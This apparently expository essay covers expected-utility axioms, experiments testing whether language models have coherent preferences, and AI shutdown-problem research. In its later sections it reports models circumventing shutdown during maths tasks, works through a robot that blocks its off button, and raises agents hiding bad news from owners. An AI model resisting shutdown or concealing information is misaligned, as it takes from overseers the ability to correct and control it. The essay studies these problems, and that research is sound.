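To test the effect of the display, the study showed another 112 people the same lotteries as plain lists of prizes and probabilities, without telling them which prizes went together. Nobody in this group violated stochastic dominance, but 83% of the classifiable violations of transitivity were intentional. Regret is therefore a doubtful explanation for these cycles, since people could not see what they would have missed. They may have had other reasons, or found the lotteries so close that they saw little point in changing their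 answers.

Both teams chose lotteries likely to produce violations, so neither 47% nor 70% is an estimate of how people regard inconsistencies in their everyday choices. An adviser who wants to know whether a client's violation is a mistake would do better to show it to the client than to rely on either figure.

### Completeness and continuity

These experiments covered neither completeness nor continuity. Nielsen and Rehbeck's first stage would not work for either, because it needs an axiom that determines which lottery a person receives. Once someone has chosen A over B and B over C, transitivity determines that she should receive A rather than C. Completeness requires her to rank A and C, but any ranking satisfies it, so it can't determine the choice. The Archimedean form of continuity can't either, because it allows her to refuse any particular risk.

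Other methods might also show whether people regard their violations as mistakes. In 1979 Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson asked people to rate their agreement with written rules from 0 to 10. This can be done for any condition, but people have no money at stake in their answers. Experimenters could also show people the pairs they had marked "don't know" and ask whether they considered the missing rankings a failing. For the Archimedean condition, they could ask someone who says she would never risk death for a dollar why she crosses the street for a bargain, which carries a small risk of death.

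For now, even a generous reading of these experiments supports only one of the three conditions behind a utility function.

### What endorsement could show

Even if nearly everyone accepted all the axioms, this would not prove that rationality requires them, since people can accept bad rules too. Half of the participants in Bayle and colleagues' experiment accepted a rule that would give them a lottery they had just passed over, and nobody takes this as evidence that the rule is rational.

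Endorsing an axiom is more relevant to a narrower claim, that someone who breaks it is failing by her own standards. But accepting a rule in the abstract is weak evidence even for that, because she may not have thought of cases where it gives an answer she dislikes. The evidence is better if she sees such a case, still accepts the rule and changes her choice. Itzhak Gilboa and his co-authors have argued that she may also value a rule in general and make an exception to it, without having to give up the rule or the exception. That would fit some of the conflicts that people left unresolved.

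People can also accept several conditions without seeing what they imply together. Nora might agree to transitivity and to both parts of Schmeidler's continuity condition, and still insist that some options are incomparable, which his theorem rules out. We could not tell from her approval of each condition which one she would give up.

Refusing to revise is also ambiguous, since the person may not have understood the axiom. Bayle and colleagues suggest this explanation for independence, branch independence and stochastic dominance, which involve mixtures of lotteries and are harder to understand.

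Asking people why they chose as they did would help. Mongin recommends reviving a few experiments from the 1970s, inspired by Allais, that elicited people's reasons and drew conclusions about rationality from them. A person's reason can determine whether she has broken an axiom. If the woman with the three lotteries says that she minds missing €24, we can add what she missed to the description of each outcome, and her cycle disappears, as Maurice's did. If she has no such reason, the cycle remains, and the adviser can ask her which of the three choices she would change.

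## Testing whether language models choose as if they had a utility function

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It will usually answer if asked whether it would rather save sixty giraffes or one human, so researchers can collect far more choices from it than from any person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used such answers to test whether a single utility function could account for a model's choices. They found that the choices were highly coherent, and more so in larger models.

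The usual procedure has three steps.

1. Ask the model to choose between the outcomes in many different pairs.
2. Give each outcome a score. Assume that before every choice some random noise is added to both scores, and that the model picks the outcome with the higher total. Then find the scores that best fit the answers.
3. Use the scores to predict choices that played no part in the fitting.

Suppose three outcomes have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the noise in each comparison follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model should then choose the first outcome over the second 69% of the time, the second over the third equally often, and the first over the third 84% of the time. The differences between these scores are meaningful, unlike those between the points we gave Nora's flats, but they measure how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, and they depend on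 the assumed noise.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) applied the procedure to seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The outcomes were political policies and rescuing various numbers of animals, people of different religions and people from different countries. For each model and type of outcome, they typically fitted the scores to about 9,000 answers and held back 5% of the pairs. The scores predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and never less than 88.9%.

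Some of those choices were probably easy to predict, since saving a thousand people is better than saving one, whatever their religion. Accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%, and lowest for policies, at 92.1%, where the options don't involve numbers of people. Even 92.1% is high enough to support the modest claim that one ranking summarises most of these models' choices.

### High accuracy without a stable ranking

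Predictive accuracy is a weak test of transitivity, and strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter one. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Choices based on a single set of scores always meet this condition if noise affects every option in the same way, because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

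Consider a model with these choice rates:

| Choice | Rate |
|---|---|
| A over B | 99% |
| B over C | 95% |
| A over C | 90% |

If we ask about each pair equally often, the ranking A, B, C predicts about 95% of the answers. But strong stochastic transitivity requires the third rate to be at least 99%. The rates also rule out a model that switches between several transitive rankings, like the adviser with three classrooms, because the sum of the first two rates minus the third is 1.04, and such a model can't exceed 1.

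A ranking can also predict a model's choices accurately even when those choices contain cycles. Suppose a model follows one ranking of twenty outcomes, except that it chooses the lowest over the highest. The ranking predicts 189 of the 190 pairs correctly, but the one exception creates 18 three-outcome cycles, one for each outcome in between.

### One ranking, several or none

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity in seven open-weight models. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items. The prompts presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels.

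All seven models violated the condition by more than sampling error could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues looked at one wording and one order at a time. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations varied greatly in size. For Qwen 3.6 on city populations, the average shortfall was barely larger than a single ranking would produce, but for OLMo 3 on the pedestrians it was about nine percentage points larger.

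Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking with noise can explain the choices, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. If the distribution differs between options, a single ranking with independent noise can violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A always scores 1, B always scores 0, and C scores 2 half the time and −3 the other half. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, but the model always chooses A over B and chooses A over C only half the time. The cycle with the athlete is harder to explain by differences in noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the option with the higher average is chosen more than half the time, however much the spread varies between options, so majority choices can't form a cycle.

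Their explanation is that a language model has several rankings. In their statistical model, each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, with some noise and an occasional random choice. This usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains for pedestrians and half-lives.

A model can have several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B seems to have one main ranking of cities that puts Denver 41st out of 50, and two others that put it third. Denver is actually the 19th largest city in the United States, so the disagreement seems to reflect patchy knowledge of Denver. Several rankings also don't explain every violation. The fit found only one ranking of the pedestrians for Gemma 4 31B, yet its choices still violated strong stochastic transitivity.

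Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of short scenes and asked which was morally worse. Each scene showed a violation of one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. They tested all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. They recorded the probability that the model assigned to answering "1" or "2" instead of asking each question many times.

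| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking matches the likelier answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking matches an answer with at least 90% probability in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities | 13 of 60 |

The first result is better than it looks, because only 0.24% of the possible answer patterns for 21 pairs are transitive, so a model that answered at random would almost never pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came closest to having a firm ranking, passing the first test in 10 of its 12 sets and the 90% test in six.

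It is quite possible that several rankings describe many language models better than one does, and that neither description is exactly right. The last result therefore need not contradict the case for several rankings, even though any choices that came from Chawla and colleagues' statistical model would pass Wasson and colleagues' test. Chawla and colleagues asked whether several rankings predict choices better than one. Wasson and colleagues asked whether any mixture of rankings fits the probabilities exactly, so a set of probabilities that narrowly misses still fails. The two teams also used different language models and questions.

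### The order of the options

Reversing the order of the two scenes should not affect which is worse, but it changed either the ranking or the places where transitivity failed in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel first among seven wrongs, but sixth when the scenes were reversed.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a single ranking and also fitted a mixture of rankings. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. But for three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets.

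Averaging can make inconsistent choices look like consistent preferences. Suppose a model always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in one set, and always chooses the reverse in another. Its average rate for every pair is 50%, as it would be if the model were indifferent between all three. The same thing can happen in the usual fitting procedure. Zhou and Ackerman asked about each pair in both orders to cancel any bias towards either position. If a model always picks whichever outcome comes first, each outcome is chosen half the time, and the fit treats the pair as a near tie.

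Such biases can be extreme. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would have given each label a 50% chance. Llama 3.1 8B came fairly close, at roughly 58 to 42, but most of the models almost always chose the same label. This bias makes no difference to the outcome when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a choice between two that are almost equally good.

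After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that the models' choices were transitive in at least 95% of the chains they tested, except for Claude 4.5 Haiku, at 86%. Choosing between portfolios is much easier than ranking moral wrongs, because only two numbers matter, return and risk. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk changed the odds between those two. For Gemma 4 31B, the average score on this test corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. A model can still favour the same portfolio after such a change, so its ranking can stay the same while the fitted scores shift.

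### What happens to a refusal

The researchers ask the model to pick one of two options, so their experiments cannot show that its preferences are complete. Chawla and colleagues note that language models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, or state that they are picking at random. Researchers handle refusals differently. Zhou and Ackerman counted an unusable answer as half a vote for each outcome, which treats a possible preferential gap as indifference. Chawla and colleagues discarded such answers. Wasson and colleagues ignored the small probability of any answer other than "1" or "2". Buchanan and Foster's "completeness" score measures only how often a model answers with one of the labels on offer.

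Slightly improving one option could help to separate gaps in preference from indifference, as it did for Nora's careers. If a model splits its answers evenly between two rescues, researchers could add one more life saved to the first. If the split stayed even, that would suggest a gap, though researchers would need many repetitions to rule out a slight shift.

### Testing all four conditions

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested each condition behind expected utility separately.

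| Condition | What a model had to do to pass |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Give the same answer when the options swap places |
| Transitivity | Avoid cycles among three options |
| Continuity | Switch only once between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, as the chance of $30 rises |
| Independence | Keep the same preference when both options are mixed with the same third lottery |

Models that wrote out their reasoning before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered at once, across several model families. The studies by Wasson and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster used models without written reasoning, so their results may understate how consistent a reasoning model would be. But reasoning does not guarantee consistency. Several of the models that Chawla and colleagues tested reason before they answer, including OLMo 3, which had the largest violations on the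 pedestrians.

The tests are also narrower than their names suggest. The completeness test detects sensitivity to order, so a model with a gap in its preferences could pass by arbitrarily settling on one option. In the continuity and independence tests, Tak and colleagues told the models to maximise their monetary gain. A model could pass by calculating averages correctly, whatever it would have preferred without the instruction. The worst outcome in the continuity example was $10, so the example could not reveal an agent like Omar, who refuses any risk of ending up with nothing.

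The written reasoning also gives some reason to doubt that the final answers express preferences. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote that it could not receive money and should therefore answer "Indifferent". It also considered choosing $30 because the user might expect that answer.

### Whether the scores describe goals

A ranking that predicts a model's answers might only summarise those answers. If it describes something the model is trying to bring about, it should also affect what the model does in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by having their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models then judged pairs of entries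 without seeing the promise.

Entries written for a high-ranking outcome won 51.2% of non-tied comparisons, no better than chance. Neither larger gaps between the scores nor letting the models reason before writing their essays made a reliable difference. The models could have done better, because entries written after a plea for maximum effort beat ordinary ones 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some outcomes. When winning would fund something plainly harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome at stake.

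Zhou and Ackerman infer that the fitted preferences are not desires that motivate a model as comparable preferences might motivate an animal. The evidence for this is good for the quality of written work but weaker for behaviour in general, since a model might treat the sponsor as fictional or follow the prompt's instruction to focus solely on the task. They also cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did match their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal. The scores may therefore predict some kinds of behaviour and not others, so using them to predict a particular behaviour requires testing them on that behaviour.

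In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for goals that concern the model itself. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In most of the game's six versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, with a severity from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. Across the 48 combinations of model and version, they found meaningfully coherent preferences in only five and no detectable trade-off in 26.

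They take this as evidence that current models lack unified preferences. But the prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and a model that always chose 3 would have followed that instruction perfectly without showing any trade-off. Its choices would also fit a utility function equal to the number of points. A missing trade-off therefore doesn't show that a model's preferences are incoherent, because the model may not consider avoiding shutdown worth losing a point.

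## Using the axioms to predict and design artificial agents

The experiments on language models tested existing systems. Some researchers have instead used the axioms to predict how more capable systems will choose, regardless of who builds them or how they work. In outline, they argue as follows.

1. If an agent breaks the axioms behind expected utility, it can end up worse off by its own standards than it needed to be, for instance because someone exploits it.
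2. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will avoid such losses.
3. Sufficiently capable artificial agents will therefore choose as if they maximised expected utility.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI. Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, argued that self-improving systems would converge on the kind of agent described in von Neumann's work on economics. He expected them to develop drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he imagined a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. The program has to weigh the two games against each other, and a utility function is a way to record how much each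 one matters.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) supports the first premise with examples. In one, a hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved two more lives for $900,000 less. If he could not have saved more lives without spending more, his choices fit a single price per life (apart from complications with options too large for his budget), even if he has no price in mind.

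Yudkowsky concedes that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but adds that people may be unable to spot the mistakes of a machine much more capable than they are. In that case, they could do no better than to model it as consistent. He describes his examples in a footnote as intuitive arguments that a theorem should exist, not proofs of one.

### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

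In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage link conditions on preferences to the existence of a utility function, and neither is about trades or losses. They are easily mistaken for results about exploitability. *AI prediction case study 5*, for example, presents the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as showing that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will be exploitable.

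Other results do concern losses, but Thornley argued that they don't help. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability can accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem is about policies, which fix what an agent does after each possible observation. Unless a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of non-zero probabilities to all circumstances, another policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

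The remaining arguments are money pumps, which rest on debatable assumptions about how the agent reasons. An agent with preferential gaps can avoid the money pump for completeness by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

Yudkowsky replied that he could fill the hole in the argument himself. He would charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny per swap, and wherever an agent had a gap in its preferences, he would swap its options in whichever direction completed a cycle. Adding the complete class theorem would then give a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the agent's policy blocks the swaps, and that the first money pump rules out only cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. Its preferences are intransitive without being cyclic. If it picked C over A, it would then pay a penny to get B and another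 to get A. An agent that foresees these trades knows that picking C means ending up with A minus two pence, so it picks A.

Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's agents to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. The comparison is weak because gaps need not make an agent passive. Nora had a gap between law and music but still preferred a better-paid law job to a worse-paid one, and an agent could pursue many goals in the same way.

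Some readers objected that Thornley's argument relies on defining "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* uses the term for two kinds of result. The first would show that an agent without a consistent ranking must be following a strategy worse than another available to it. The second shows that if an agent's choices or beliefs have certain properties, we can describe them with a certain mathematical structure. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is of the second kind, so the objection to his terminology is fair. But it doesn't support the prediction, which needs a theorem of the first kind that covers completeness.

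Even a flawless money pump would not be enough to predict that artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. The academic with cyclic preferences had no practical reason to change them if she would never meet a corrupt dean, and an artificial agent may never meet anyone who would exploit it. The second premise therefore requires a process that removes the violations, such as training, competition or self-modification. Thornley accepts that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to an expected utility maximiser, but he denies that the threat of exploitation would turn an agent with preferential gaps into one.

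### Why the conclusion can be empty

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises a separate objection from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. He argues that even if the conclusion is true, it yields no predictions, because a two-line proof shows that every policy maximises expected utility for some utility function over whole histories. A history is everything the agent observes and does from start to finish.

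- Give a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.
- Following the policy then has an expected utility of 1 whatever the world does, and no policy can have more.

If utility is assigned to whole histories, a robot that only twitches is an expected utility maximiser, and so is the academic who pays the dean $60 to end up where she started. Her utility function assigns 1 to histories in which she makes those three trades. People do have preferences about histories, though this construction looks like a trick. In AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace points out that someone who pays an airline to fly them away and back has not fallen for a money pump, though they end up where they began with less money.

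To get a prediction, we have to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose a cleaning robot's utility depends only on how clean the floor is at six o'clock. If it twitches all afternoon and leaves dirt it knows how to remove, it is not maximising that utility. Yudkowsky's examples include such restrictions, since his administrator cares only about lives.

But once we restrict the options in this way, Thornley's objection applies again. An agent that avoids money pumps by remembering what it has turned down may have no utility function over final outcomes. It always has one over whole histories, so the prediction is trivial for those, but the prediction remains unproved for anything narrower.

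Grace still thinks, as her title indicates, that the arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. That seems right for a system that already has a fairly narrow goal. A robot that wants clean floors has a reason to change its habits if it finds that they waste battery power, but a robot that wants to twitch doesn't. We need evidence about how a robot was trained and what it does to know which kind it is, and the axioms can't replace that evidence.

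### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

A designer can ask which axioms an agent should satisfy instead of which ones it will. Thornley wants to use violations of completeness to design agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets out a 2024 theorem by Thornley that shows why such agents are difficult to design.

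Suppose a delivery robot values its day's work at 10 if it stays on and at 4 if someone shuts it down at noon. The chance of a shutdown is 50%, but the robot can lower it to 10% by blocking its off button or raise it to 90% by pressing the button.

| Action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 | 7.0 |
| Block it | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 | 9.4 |
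| Press it | 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 | 4.6 |

The robot blocks the button, but it would press the button if it valued being shut down more than staying on. Thornley's theorem also applies to some agents that do not maximise expected utility. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has transitive preferences, reasons backwards from later choices and does not mind tampering with the button in itself.

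If we made the robot indifferent by valuing both outcomes at 10, one extra parcel to deliver in the afternoon would break the tie, and the robot would block the button again. Small improvements don't remove a preferential gap, so Thornley proposes that an agent should prefer one history to another only if both have the same length. The robot would prefer delivering ten parcels to nine in a full day, and four to three in half a day, but it would have a preferential gap between every full day and every half day. However many parcels we added to the afternoon, it would have no reason to hasten or delay its shutdown.

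The dispute about coherence theorems matters in practice here, because if exploitation forced capable agents to fill the gaps in their preferences, this robot might develop a preference between long and short days after its designers had finished designing it.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training agents in grid worlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time and collects coins. An agent could make the game last longer by stepping on a button that delayed shutdown. They used a reward called DReST ("discounted reward for same-length histories"), which gives less for coins when an agent keeps choosing the same game length. To maximise its reward, an agent has to vary the length and collect as many coins as it can in games of each length.

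They scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths, it is 1 for an agent that chooses each half the time, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a history of that length. According to Thorstad, the trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

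An indifferent agent might also choose at random. But agents trained to be neutral keep randomising when the longer game offers more coins, which suggests a gap in their preferences rather than indifference. Nora's careers passed the same small-improvement test. Grid-world experiments don't show whether a far more capable agent would keep this pattern.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that such an agent ignores something it ought to care about. Suppose a game lasts long enough to collect one coin, but pressing the button extends it enough to collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets two coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet it gets a perfect Usefulness score, because it collects every available coin in each length of game. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the ordinary agent would get 100 and the neutral one would average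 50.5.

He compares the neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid. The tax dodger forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how pressing the button affects how long it can collect coins.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the designers want the agent to disregard the extra 99 coins. An agent that responded to them would have a reason to resist shutdown whenever staying on was valuable enough. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss, so the disagreement is about whether it is worth accepting.

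Thorstad doubts that it is, because he thinks the case for expecting dangerous resistance is incomplete. A request to shut down gives an agent new information. If the delivery robot learns that its owner urgently wants it off, it may conclude that carrying on would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also object to defying them. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something disgusting from the pavement but drops it when told to. Thornley's theorem allows for the new information, but it then predicts compliance only if the agent cares enough about the harm. The argument therefore depends on what agents will value, which the axioms don't specify.

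Experiments partly support both sides. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. But Schlatter and colleagues found that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over what users write. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none faced a task where carrying on would do serious harm, so I would not use the results to decide whether later agents need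 to be neutral.

### What a robot learns from forced choices

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn it from the person's choices. The robot can carry out its plan, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either allows the plan or switches the robot off.

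Suppose the robot thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person, while doing nothing is worth 0.

| The person's judgement | Carry out the plan | Defer |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong 20% of the time | 2 | 3.4 |
| Wrong 40% of the time | 2 | 1.8 |

The robot does best by deferring to a person who is right often enough. But if it is certain that the plan is worth 10, it expects 10 from carrying it out and only 8 from deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time, so it goes ahead. In general, a robot has a reason to defer to a fallible person only if it is uncertain about what people want. When Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 of these games, a robot that kept only its best guess about the person's utility never deferred.

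Incomplete preferences can make a person look fallible when she isn't. Nora had one utility function that gave more weight to income and another that gave more weight to music. If she has to choose between law at €60,000 and the orchestra, she might combine the two functions with whatever weights come to mind. With the scores we gave her jobs, she picks law when income gets more than half the weight and the orchestra when it gets less. Her choice may therefore change from day to day, although she never picks law at €59,500 over law at €60,000. A robot that assumes she has one utility function will treat the changes as errors. If it is also certain of its estimate of that function, it will have no reason to defer to her.

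Chatbot developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better and train the model on the results. Benavoli and colleagues consider this procedure flawed from the start, and recommend letting people say that they can't compare the answers. A robot can then learn several utility functions at once. In one of their examples, it recovered both of a simulated person's utility functions from 100 choices.

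They prove that when a rational person can leave options unranked, deferring is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better. This guarantee is weaker than it may appear, because if Nora can't rank the robot's plan against doing nothing, carrying out the plan isn't dominated either. Deferring is then maximal but not optimal, so the designer still has to tell the robot to choose it.

### Putting the shutdown command first

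For the shutdown problem, Benavoli and colleagues drop the Archimedean condition. They first consider giving the robot a fixed bonus for obeying, whether the person tells it to shut down or to stay on. This works if the bonus is larger than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each task the robot could finish by ignoring a shutdown command is worth 30. The robot obeys when it has three tasks left but disobeys when it has four, because they are worth 120. An infinite bonus would fix this, but the robot could no longer tell a good task from a poor one, since infinity plus 30 is no more than infinity plus 10.

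Their answer is lexical priority. The robot first compares its options by whether they obey the shutdown command, and uses the value of its tasks only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command, and the robot still chooses the most valuable tasks when it has permission to continue.

The word "requires" in their title is too strong, because a finite bonus is enough whenever the robot's possible gains are limited. Their model also leaves out chance. The robot sets shutdown to on or off, so it never has to compare a 99.9999% chance of obeying with a slightly higher one. A real robot would have to, and lexical priority could then make it neglect its work to keep checking its off switch. They notice that a rule against killing has the same problem, since it might forbid a robot to drive at all, but they think a shutdown command is clear enough to avoid this.

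The ranking also has a gap, because it applies only once the person has given a command. A robot that would obey either a command to shut down or a command to stay on satisfies its first priority in both cases, so the tie-breaker determines which command it would like to receive. A robot that gets more done by staying on would therefore prefer not to be told to stop, and might hide bad news from its owner. Thornley's agent is meant to have no such preference, at the cost in coins that Thorstad describes.

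### Agents that find a choice hard

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot recognise a preferential gap because their designers build them to optimise. A self-driving car, for example, adds up scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, using weights that engineers have chosen. These totals rank every pair of routes, so the car can rate two routes as equally good but never as incomparable.

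Some systems instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. Researchers have done this for rules on how far a donated liver may travel, and left the final choice to policymakers. Wider sharing reduces regional inequality but increases transport time. But such a list doesn't identify gaps either. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better on one objective, so both stay on the list, although nobody would find the choice hard.

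Wang suggests giving an agent several scoring functions with slightly different weights, like the two that represented Nora's gaps, so that it can recognise a hard choice when the functions disagree. The limitation therefore comes from how people usually build agents, not from computation itself. Finding out which weights are acceptable is harder. Wang doubts that ordinary people can reliably tell a gap from indifference or uncertainty when they supply the data. The doubt about indifference looks excessive, given how rarely Nielsen and Rigotti's participants answered "don't know" about two identical gambles, but the doubt about uncertainty is harder to dismiss.

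An agent that recognises a hard choice still has to do something, and a self-driving car can't hand every such choice to its passenger. Tossing a coin is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, but it seems wrong for the student Jean-Paul Sartre described, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Wang thinks people can settle such choices by deliberating until they form a preference, and that an AI agent could do the same only if it had the autonomy to modify its own objectives. Giving an agent that autonomy would be risky if its safety depended on gaps in its preferences, because it might also form a preference about whether to keep running.

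## When a decision rule amounts to maximising utility

A doctor treating a young child for pneumonia has to decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic that could stop working if doctors overuse it. In 2002, J. E. Fischer and colleagues proposed a simple rule. The doctor first checks how long the child has had a fever, and does not prescribe the antibiotic if it has been less than two days. Otherwise, the doctor checks the child's age and prescribes only if the child is at least three. A doctor who follows this rule assigns no utilities and makes no trade-offs. Yet Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti prove in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* (2008) that people who follow rules of this kind choose as if they were maximising a utility function.

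They call such a rule a checklist, an ordered list of properties that each option either has or lacks. The agent goes through the properties in order and, at each one, discards the remaining options that lack it, unless they all do.

The doctor has two options for a particular child: prescribing the drug and not prescribing it. The first property is "withholding the drug from a child with less than two days of fever", and the second is "withholding the drug from a child under three". Suppose the child is two and has had a fever for three days. Neither option has the first property, so both remain. Only not prescribing has the second, so the doctor discards prescribing. We can rewrite any flowchart of yes-or-no questions, and some rules stated in a logical language, as a checklist.

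Now suppose Nora chooses between four flats by checking first for a commute under 30 minutes and then for a rent under €1,000.

| Flat | Commute under 30 minutes | Rent under €1,000 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Yes | Yes | 1/3 + 1/9 |
| F | Yes | No | 1/3 |
| G | No | Yes | 1/9 |
| H | No | No | 0 |

If all four are available, the first property removes G and H, and the second removes F. If only G and H are available, neither has a short commute, so both stay and Nora chooses G on rent. From any menu, she takes the flat nearest the top of the table.

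### Why checklists maximise utility

The proof orders the rows of answers alphabetically, with "yes" before "no". The first answer on which two different rows differ determines their order, so the ranking is complete. It is transitive for the same reason that alphabetical order is. An option remains after the checklist is applied exactly when no other available option ranks above it.

We can turn this ranking into a utility function by giving an option 1/3 for having the first property, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third and so on. The properties after any given one are together worth at most half as much as that property, so they can never outweigh it. This works even for an endless list, as long as every property has a numbered place. A utility function therefore exists whenever a checklist settles each decision after finitely many properties.

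Psychologists and marketing researchers call such rules non-compensatory, because no number of later advantages can make up for failing an earlier question. Rules with deal-breakers also fit. For example, a car buyer may refuse any car that costs $30,000 or more or lacks a manual gearbox. We can treat walking away as an option that meets both requirements, so it remains when every car is ruled out.

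Each extra property doubles the number of levels a checklist can separate. Three properties can separate eight levels. The first picks out levels 5 to 8, the second picks out 3, 4, 7 and 8, and the third picks out 2, 4, 6 and 8. Twenty properties can separate 1,048,576 levels. An agent who looked first for the best of a million levels, then the second best and so on, might need 999,999 properties.

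The short list is less practical than it sounds. Its twentieth property would pick out every second level in the entire ranking, so someone would have to know the ranking before writing the list. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. The antibiotic rule can be reduced to a single property, "being what the rule recommends", but that would not help a doctor who didn't know the rule.

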